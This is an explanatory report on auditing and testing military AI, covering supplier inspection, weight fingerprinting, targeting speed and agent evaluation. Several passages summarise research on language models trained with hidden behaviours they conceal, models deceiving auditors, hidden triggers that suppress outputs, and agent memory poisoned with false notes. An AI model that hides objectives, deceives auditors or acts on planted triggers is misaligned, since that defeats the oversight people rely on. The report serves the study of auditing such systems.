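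A security-cleared independent assessor can study the files on the ministry's behalf and report conclusions. Companies may find this easier to accept than inspection by officials who also deal with their competitors. But an assessor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The ministry should appoint the assessor itself, and ask for the reasons behind each conclusion and a list of everything the company declined to show.

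With a government-run test interface, the ministry hosts a locked copy of the model, and testers can send it inputs but cannot open it. The ministry can keep its test images hidden, but the company may worry about imitation. Goyal and colleagues note that people can extract training data or train a copycat model through query access alone. A tight limit on queries would reduce that risk but also rule out tests with a million altered images. It seems better to restrict who may send queries and to log each query.

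A model card is the least burdensome option for the company and provides the weakest evidence, but it is more useful if its claims are specific enough to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as an evaluation of evidence against a specified claim, with a defined scope and criteria. A tester can check "finds 90% of lorries at two kilometres in rain" much more easily than "works in bad weather". If the contract makes the specific claim a warranty, the company is liable when the claim is wrong.

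### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain supervised a reading room of this kind for at least ten years. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. Huawei already supplied the British operator BT, and the centre became necessary as Huawei won contracts with other operators, according to UK Government (2013).

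Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff were security-cleared British personnel. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the risk of Huawei "effectively policing themselves", as ISPreview's *UK intelligence committee raises security concerns over BT's Chinese kit* (2013) reported. The committee wanted GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to employ the staff or, failing that, stronger oversight, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The government chose stronger oversight and gave GCHQ the leading role in future senior appointments.

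From 2014 a senior GCHQ official chaired the centre's oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the board accepted the firm's favourable verdict for 2020, although Huawei had delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late. The board also described a more serious problem, a contractual matter that in practice limited officials' choice of products for the centre to examine.

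In 2018 the inspectors completed 39 product evaluations and told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's report on that year. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe functions for handling memory, but some code redefined a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, which a reviewer who had seen only the rules would have missed. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

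The officials learned more when they chose what to look at. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing software components and some evidence that its staff followed it. The NCSC then picked OpenSSL and asked for specific searches of the live development database. The searches found an unmanageable number of permitted OpenSSL versions, some with known vulnerabilities.

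#### Why it gave only limited assurance

The board's first three reports concluded that the risks to national security were under control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Puts Huawei on the Naughty Step for Security Issues*. In its report on 2018, after eight years of inspections, the board offered only limited assurance.

One reason was that the centre could not show that it was inspecting the right code. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into a binary, the file that runs on the equipment. The centre read the source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. The inspectors therefore tried to build matching binaries themselves. They found that Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds and some of its tools could produce different results from the same code. One of four pilot products had a repeatable build,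 but no British operator could install that version.

The other reason was that Huawei had no credible plan to fix the underlying faults. It proposed to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering, but the board considered this only an initial budget for unspecified activities. By the end of 2020 Huawei had supplied eight product builds that the NCSC could link to their source code, but the board found no overall improvement in quality that year.

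Political decisions then overtook the centre's work. In 2020 the NCSC feared that new American trade restrictions on Huawei would prevent it from giving enough assurance for some products, and advised operators to stop buying them. In 2022 the government directed 35 telecoms companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025* (2025). TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the oversight board's work had ended by June 2024.

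#### How far the case applies to weapons

A defence ministry could copy much of the arrangement, including staff vetting, the yearly audit and shared control of the building. When the centre moved in 2018, British security teams and Huawei's headquarters each had to approve the new premises. The ministry would also have an advantage, because it buys the weapon itself and can make inspection a condition of the contract. In Britain, private operators bought the equipment, and the government relied partly on Huawei's concern for its reputation, which may be weaker in an arms maker with no competitor.

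Speed is a bigger problem. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate each relevant product at least every two years, while the Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. The centre also needed about 40 people for a single supplier, and a country short of AI specialists would struggle to find that many for every contractor.

The centre's task was also different, because it looked for security flaws. A specialist can find many of those by reading code, but nobody can check a recogniser's weights by reading them line by line. The centre did not have to judge whether a person could stop the equipment in time, either. Its record is good evidence that an arrangement to open a supplier's source code can last for years, but rather discouraging evidence about how quickly inspection improves products.

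### Tying the reviewed version to the fielded one

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character string for a file of any size. Changing one weight among billions produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The reviewer can record the fingerprint of the weights she tested, and a year later a technician can compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the drone. The company reveals almost nothing by sharing the fingerprint, because nobody can work back from it to the weights.

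For code, the reviewer also needs a reproducible build, in which the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same binary. She can then build the drone's control program from the code she has read and compare its fingerprint with that of the contractor's version. Even a different date stamp inside the file will change the fingerprint, which does not show whether the difference is a harmless date or a hidden command. The Huawei centre accepted binaries that were equivalent but not identical, so people had to explain every difference.

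Weights are easier to check in one way, because the contractor just copies them onto the drone. If the contractor compresses them to fit a smaller computer, the fingerprint changes, and the reviewer should test and fingerprint the compressed file. Proving that the weights came from particular training images is much harder. A second training run usually produces different weights, because of random choices and tiny rounding differences between processors, so the reviewer cannot check the contractor's account by repeating the training and comparing fingerprints.

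A fingerprint also covers only the files used to compute it. If someone lowers the confidence threshold in a separate settings file from 90% to 60%, the drone will mark many more vehicles even though its weights haven't changed. The record should therefore include the settings and the surrounding software. The technician checking the drone should also read the stored files with trusted equipment, because a tampered drone could display the correct fingerprint while running something else.

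None of this shows that the model behaves well. The HCSEC Oversight Board stressed that a link between source and binary gives no assurance about quality or security. If the approved recogniser misses tanks under netting, a perfect match means the drone in service misses them too. But the match also means the reviewer's test results still apply to that drone, at least in conditions like those of the tests.

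### What access to a model's internals adds

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which only lets the auditor send queries and see the outputs. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) points out that their paper gave no concrete procedure for auditing with access to a model's internals. In a 2025 exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a language model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. Because the successful team also had the training data, the result does not show how much the weights alone contributed.

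*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) found less benefit from white-box methods. The researchers trained 56 versions of an open language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. Its best tool, which used a second AI model to write many different openings for the target to continue as raw text, raised the success rate to 58.0%. On one group of models, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made little difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations.

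The investigator may have caused some of the failures, since it sometimes had useful evidence from a tool but didn't draw the right conclusion. Human specialists might do better. The best-performing black-box tool needs an interface that accepts raw text. A supplier's normal chat window may not, so a contract for black-box tests should specify one that does.

White-box methods look more useful when a model's explanations are missing or misleading. In *Pando* (2026), simple questioning matched or beat every white-box method when the model explained its answers faithfully. Without faithful explanations, some white-box methods did better, and the paper highlights those that trace an output to the inputs that most influenced it. The drone's recogniser is closer to this second case, because it marks a tank without explaining why. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* also reports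 substantial bias in language models where a black-box test showed little.

Goyal and colleagues studied how far extra test data or computing power can make up for missing access. They trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their access, test data and computing power.

- **Comparing averages.** The auditor estimated the gap between a model's average outputs for two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was reasonably large, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
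- **Catching a switched answer.** The developer secretly reported the model's response to a different input. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor who saw only final predictions stayed at about 0.5 however much data it had. Scores improved with access to internal layers.
- **Detecting lies.** With 3,000 written replies from a language model, the auditor scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 replies and one internal layer it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 replies and one layer, 0.98. Further layers added little.

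If the official wants to know whether the recogniser makes more mistakes on fishing boats than on warships, she is comparing averages, so she should probably ask for more pictures before asking for the model's weights. More pictures may not help if she suspects that a contractor's remote interface returns answers from a different model or input. She could then ask for access to the model's internal layers or, more simply, run the model on the ministry's own computers.

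The numbers from these experiments will not transfer to a weapon. The first two experiments used tiny models with five input values. With full access, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on new kinds, and more access sometimes lowered the score on new kinds. Tests with planted behaviours have a similar weakness. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes, it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours would also find faults that arise naturally.

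### A "trade-secret-safe" design

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon prompted a proposal that largely avoids the question of inspection. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that the state should own the software around a commercial model and treat the model as a replaceable part. They call their design "trade-secret-safe" because the paper withholds details of their own method, the Energetic Paradigm. The design would also let a supplier keep its weights secret, since the state's software needs only the model's outputs.

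The system has six layers:

1. The input layer records where data came from and how reliable it is.
2. One or more commercial or government models produce summaries, warnings or options.
3. State-owned software decides which model gets each task and when to switch to another or call in a person.
4. A review layer applies the state's own restrictions to the outputs.
5. An authorisation layer blocks any consequential action until a designated person or institution approves it.
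6. An audit layer logs the model version, prompts, human interventions and results, and allows a quick return to an earlier version.

Suppose a headquarters uses one company's model to summarise drone reports, and the company withdraws it. Because every model's output goes into a common format, staff can connect a competitor's model without changing the approval rules or logs. People can reject an output without disrupting the rest of the work, and can see which model, data and rules produced it. Doubtful cases go to someone more senior, and no model can trigger an attack by itself.

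This is a sensible way to deal with a supplier that changes its terms, but it works less well when the supplier's model is faulty. The state's layers can stop a bad recommendation only if they detect that it is bad. If a hidden trigger makes the model omit a tank from its output, the review layer has nothing to check. A second company's model might catch the omission, unless both companies built on the same base model. Replacing a model is also harder than the common format suggests, because two models that each report 90% confidence may be wrong at very different rates, and operators who know the old model's mistakes have to learn the new one's.

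Wei and Shu acknowledge that their argument is conceptual and that they ran no experiments. They leave open whether a system would keep working after a change of model, whether its logs would stay complete, and how it would cope with poor communications, enemy deception or a cloud failure. Their design is for command support, so fitting several interchangeable models into a small drone could be even harder. A ministry could begin with a cheap trial at a headquarters, disconnecting the main model without warning during an exercise and measuring how long the staff take to regain their earlier speed and accuracy.

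## Reviewing faster targeting systems and AI agents

Reviewers who have access to a system still need a standard to judge it by. In 2026 Britain, Japan and the United States all pushed for faster military decisions, and some of their official wording on human control changed. The systems also changed, as armed forces began to buy AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task, carry it out with other software and choose each step based on what they have found so far.

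### Why armed forces want speed

Military planners have a strong case for speed. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, considers a British brigade fighting a much larger Russian army formation. One such formation recently had 170 drone crews, and some such drones can help direct ballistic missiles over 100 kilometres. The crews, radars and headquarters give off radio signals, but they also move and hide. The British could detect hundreds of possible targets but have only a short time to hit some of them.

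A counter-terrorism force might plan one operation every few weeks, while a large war could produce hundreds of targets a day. One European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. By some reports, American forces carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, or about one every 48 seconds.

Slow approval can also lead to deaths. If a headquarters finds an enemy launcher at noon and approves a strike at 12:30, the launcher may have fired on soldiers or a town in between. The Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos reported that Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, because adversaries will not accept the same limits. He said this was consistent with government policy. The Pentagon's April targeting doctrine similarly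 states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reported.

High volume and short deadlines are separate problems. If one person spent ten minutes on each target, 3,000 targets a day would take 500 hours of work, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could provide that many people, so volume alone is a weak reason to remove human approval. But extra staff do not help if a launcher will drive away in two minutes. A project office that wants automatic approval should show how many of its targets disappear that fast.

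Faster approval also helps less if other steps stay slow. Tollast and colleagues note that an enemy can send false radio and radar signals, so staff often need a camera to confirm a target, and many units compete for the same cameras. Ammunition is limited too. Quick but uncoordinated strikes could wear an enemy down without defeating it. According to the UK Defence Journal, the paper describes the campaigns in Iran and Gaza as historic in speed and scale but does not yet count either as a strategic victory. Leonardo, Thales and two other companies that sell to armed forces supported the research, so a bias against new targeting technology seems unlikely.

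### What JSP 936 asks of projects and suppliers

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is the country's main policy on the safe use of military AI. Its cover note says the ministry should adopt AI "at pace" while assuring its staff, Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely.

Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles for AI, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The officer works for the organisation that buys and uses the AI, which raises the same doubt about independence as Japan's internal panel.

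Lawyers also review new weapons under Article 36. For aircraft, *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) refers to a certification document that the Military Aviation Authority has to agree. It also suggests outside guidance, including a University of York method for building a safety case for machine learning. Two standards bodies were still working on a common certification standard.

According to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, suppliers must show that they are competent and provide assurance for their AI products, including evidence of where the data came from. The system must work reliably in its "operational design domain", the conditions its engineers designed it for, and someone must monitor its performance continuously.

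Burges Salmon reports that the ministry's guidance for industry treats a model card as insufficient and adds data cards and system cards. For the armed drone from earlier sections, the model card might give the recogniser's accuracy, while the system card would have to cover the risks of the whole drone, including its radio link and the operator's screen. This is useful because many failures of human control occur outside the model. But a general duty to "provide assurance" does not specify that the supplier must hand over weights or training images, so an official who needs them still has to list them in the contract.

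Teams may also struggle to know how much evidence is enough. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Farrow, 2026) reviews the directive's requirements and identifies eight areas where they are difficult to apply, including the adequacy of evidence and argument. The review interprets the directive's text, so it shows where projects are likely to have trouble but not how often they do.

The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that officials asked the outside panel for advice on putting the directive into practice and arranged briefings from the army and the Submarine Delivery Agency. The minutes also record a warning that responsible AI "is not free", because budgets have to cover training, skills and technical assurance. In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that the panel had been inactive. If so, the senior officers have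 been applying the directive with less outside criticism while the ministry is asking for much more automation.

### "Autonomous by default, human by exception"

The Bureau also reported on newly released British documents that describe a targeting system as "autonomous by default, human by exception". The phrase does not show which steps would run without a person. Letting software approve strikes by default would be much more serious than letting it collect pictures that way.

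Other ministry wording gives people a larger role. Britain is developing a Digital Targeting Web, which will be a series of connected systems, according to POST, Parliament's science research office. The Ministry of Defence tells companies what it needs in *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026). It asks for software that identifies targets automatically and presents them to users. It also states that humans "need to remain in the loop" and that operators will validate the AI's outputs. Since 2022, British policy has required human involvement appropriate to the context, a standard about as flexible as the American one.

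If people step in only when the software refers a case to them, a reviewer also has to check whether it refers the right cases. Suppose a system handles 3,000 targets a day and refers 150 doubtful ones to staff. If 1% of the other 2,850 are also doubtful, about 28 doubtful targets pass each day without anyone looking at them. Trials of the staff would not reveal this, because they never see those targets. Testers would have to take a random sample of the unreferred targets and ask people to judge them without knowing how the software classified them.

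The Digital Targeting Web's team wrote on one slide that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". According to the UK Defence Journal, Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards are extra steps and slow a process down even when a machine carries them out. That is true of a new check, but automating an existing one can save time, for instance when software compares a target with the list of protected sites in a second instead of an hour. Speeding up targeting is therefore a reasonable goal for engineers who build checks, but a dangerous basis for deciding which checks to keep.

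Some practitioners the researchers interviewed doubted the need for rigorous safeguards, on the grounds that the enemy has none. According to the paper, ministers will probably leave most strike decisions in a large war to mid-level or even junior commanders. Reviewers should therefore run their trials with those commanders, because a specialist at a quiet headquarters may catch errors that a tired captain would miss.

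The Challenge Book asks for audit trails that nobody can alter and a clear record of each decision. Such records will matter more as the number of suppliers grows. Oracle, BT, Faculty AI, Plextek and Deloitte are among the suppliers for Asgard, the British Army's targeting project, according to Computer Weekly. If one company's software finds a vehicle, another's ranks it and a third's shows it on a screen, investigators will need these records to see where a mistake began.

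On 24 August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). The article calls for mandatory testing alongside such investment. Combat data is valuable, but reviewers would have to check how a recogniser trained on data from Ukraine performs in places such as Arctic Norway.

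### Japan's Defence AI Vision

On 27 November 2026 Japan's Defence Ministry replaced its 2024 AI policy with a Defence AI Vision. The old policy said that "human involvement must be ensured", while the new one says that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*. The article describes the new language on human oversight as stronger.

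The new wording is certainly clearer about who answers for a mistake, but it may not require people to do more. As under the 2025 guideline, a commander could claim both command and responsibility after choosing only the area and the type of target. "Involvement" is vague too, but it at least gives people reason to ask what the person did during the attack. The new wording could therefore tighten the rules on blame while loosening those on control.

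The vision's five principles include keeping human judgment in decisions and not blindly accepting AI recommendations. Research, development and use must also comply with international humanitarian law and domestic law. The ministry wants to choose its AI systems independently, keep control of important data and avoid excessive dependence on any one technology, product or vendor.

The principle on vendors could help reviewers more than the wording on command. A project office that has to avoid depending on one company has a good reason to ask for design records, a common data format and the right to test a replacement, but it still has to write these items into the contract. Without the design records, a new supplier would have to start again.

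The vision revises the general policy, and the 2025 guideline on research and development is a separate document, so the technical review presumably still uses the same questions, including the one about making algorithms clear. The guideline still rules out lethal weapons that work "completely without human involvement". If the ministry later changes that sentence to match the vision, weapons that choose their own targets within an area could become easier to approve. The vision covers use as well as development, which might give the ministry a reason to review models that change after they enter service.

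### Why agents strain existing tests

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its AI agents are meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Cameron Stanley, then its chief AI officer, said the network would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV.

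*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether current tests can support promises like these. It divides the case for trusting a system into three parts. The claim states what must be true, such as "the network does not recommend protected sites". The evidence is what testers observed, perhaps 500 exercises without such a recommendation. The argument explains why the results of those exercises should apply to real operations. The paper concludes that agents mainly weaken the argument, because a system in service may no longer behave as it did in the exercises.

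They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. From these practices they derived eight assumptions that AI agents weaken. The examples below suppose that a headquarters uses agents to find and rank targets.

| What tests assume | How an agent could break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can describe the range of possible behaviour | It combines its tools in a way that nobody planned |
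| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses its own sources and skips the database that lists schools |
| Connections to other systems stay fixed | Staff link it to a weapons-allocation program after approval |
| Repeated tests give similar results | The same order produces a different plan on Tuesday |
| Earlier results stay valid | It has stored three months of officers' corrections |
| The objective stays the same | It was looking for radars but starts to favour launchers |
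| Parts that work alone also work together | One agent sends supplies over a bridge that another plans to bomb |
| An operator can supervise it | She sees a two-line summary of work by six agents |

The number of steps matters because each step's output becomes the next step's input. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right. If errors were independent and nothing corrected them, the whole chain would be right only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Real agents sometimes notice an error and sometimes build on it, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A tester cannot work out the true figure from a test of single answers.

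Agents also make it less clear what counts as a human decision. An officer may approve every target on the list, but the agent chose which sources to search and which candidates to leave out. Richard and colleagues treat choosing the sources as a kind of decision right, since it determines what information the commander can reason with. Reviewers who check only the final approval would miss these earlier choices.

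The paper has important limits. It uses public documents, so secret programmes may already test agents better than it suggests. The researchers chose their dozen or so interviewees through personal contacts. They inferred most of the problems from how agents work and ran no tests, so the paper identifies where the reasoning behind a test could fail but doesn't measure how often agents fail. The concern is still credible because OpenAI and Anthropic, which know their own models best, both disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes in July 2026.

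### How much confidence tests can justify

Richard and colleagues find that the published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "the network is safe for command use". They think testers could support narrower claims, provided the methods mature:

- **A limited mission.** Testers could show that the agent finds a certain share of radars in one sea area, using six named data sources. The claim lapses if staff move it elsewhere.
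- **Correct steps as well as a correct answer.** Testers check which sources the agent used and in what order, because it may reach the right target by luck.
- **Limits that software enforces.** A separate program could block any recommendation unless the agent had checked the list of protected sites in the past hour.
- **Known variation between runs.** Testers repeat the same task many times and report the spread of results instead of a single score.

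The last of these requires many test runs. If an agent leaves a school off its map in one run out of 20, a single test will miss the fault 95% of the time. Testers need 59 runs of that scenario for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab shows why the steps matter. It reportedly killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to War on the Rocks, an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target from out-of-date data, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. Tollast and colleagues note that others have attributed the strike to human error. Both accounts could be partly true. If the data was old, a test against the same database would have marked the recommendation correct, but a check of the steps could have shown the date of the entry.

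The paper does not assess whether an operator can supervise agents, even though it lists this among the weakened assumptions. Assessing supervision requires trials with people, which the paper's methods do not cover. Measuring whether an operator trusts a system the right amount also makes little sense until it is known how well the system performs. The paper therefore offers the least support for the Pentagon's promise about human judgment. Officials could start with trials that use planted errors, but they would have to hide some of the errors several steps back, in a source or summary that the operator would see only if she looked for it.

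### When a system changes in service

An agent's behaviour can change even if its weights stay the same. Suppose an agent stores officers' corrections and reads the relevant ones before each answer. After three months it has 2,000 notes, and the fingerprint of its weights still matches the approved version. But if one officer repeatedly told it to ignore a faulty radar, it may keep ignoring that radar after engineers have repaired it. A record of the approved version should therefore include the agent's memory.

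Before an AI agent is fielded, reviewers can check who may add to its memory, whether staff can read and delete entries, and how quickly the agent can return to an approved state. They can test it with an empty memory, a typical one and one filled with false notes, as an enemy might do, and check that its fixed limits hold in each case. They cannot establish every way the agent will change, because its behaviour may depend on notes that have not yet been written.

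The armed forces could remove much of the uncertainty by wiping an agent's memory at the end of each shift. The agent would then start the next shift close to its tested state. But wiping would also delete information that the next officer needs, and retaining that information is often the reason for buying the agent. If a system retrains its own weights, it is safer to train a copy, test it and let people decide when to install it. This delays improvements, which can be dangerous in a war where the enemy changes tactics every few weeks.

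Richard and colleagues conclude that the decision to field an agent has to continue throughout its service. They recommend monitoring, repeated measurement of its normal performance and gradual fielding. Where tests cannot settle a question, they want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty and conditions under which the evidence expires. In practice, a new review could be due when:

- the contractor changes the weights, instructions or settings;
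- staff connect a new tool, data source or agent;
- commanders want to use the system for another mission or region;
- results on a fixed set of test scenarios fall outside the range that reviewers accepted;
- the approval reaches its expiry date.

A full review after every change would be impractical. A new weather feed might need a day of tests, whereas permission to assign weapons should require a full review. The expiry date is crude but necessary, because a growing memory has no obvious point at which the change becomes large. The Pentagon's directive requires new approvals after substantial changes to a weapon's algorithms or missions, but an official could easily overlook a system that changed a little every day.

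### Drones that attack after losing their link

Review before fielding matters even more for a drone that attacks after losing its radio link, because nobody can correct it in flight. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off human control. Oikonomikos Tachydromos reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout can recognise and attack set categories of military target. It also says that Russia reportedly uses Lancet drones with advanced autonomous targeting, though the human role in their final decisions is unclear.

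War on the Rocks reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine. Outsiders should treat such claims carefully, because a drone's capabilities do not show how it operated on a particular flight, and wreckage may not reveal whether an operator still had control.

The military argument for letting drones attack without live approval is strongest when jamming cuts the link to their operators. A force that requires live approval may be unable to use its drones when it needs them. The operator may also have approved the target just before the link failed. Continuing that attack is very different from searching for a new target, so reviewers should assess the two functions separately.

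Suppose the drone wrongly identifies one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a tank. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false identification is about 0.5% when it sees five civilian vehicles on a deserted stretch of front, and about 39% when it sees 500 on a busy road. An operator with a working link to the drone could reject most of the false identifications, but without a link each one could become an attack. The same recogniser may therefore be acceptable over the deserted front but not over the road.

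Before the armed forces field the drone, reviewers can test whether it stays within its area without satellite navigation, when its permission to attack runs out, and how often it confuses civilian vehicles with military ones in that terrain. They can then approve the mode for specified places, times and types of target. They cannot confirm that the area will be empty on the day, so a commander has to judge that from recent information. The drone needs a new review if the armed forces want to use it where there are more civilians, extend its search time or add a type of target, even if the software stays the same.

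These drones are also much harder to monitor in service than an agent at a headquarters. A drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its log, and with the link down it cannot send a copy first. The armed forces may learn that the drone hit something without learning what its software had identified it as. Before they rely on the mode, they should test it in flight with recorders and dummy warheads under real jamming, and repeat the tests after each update.
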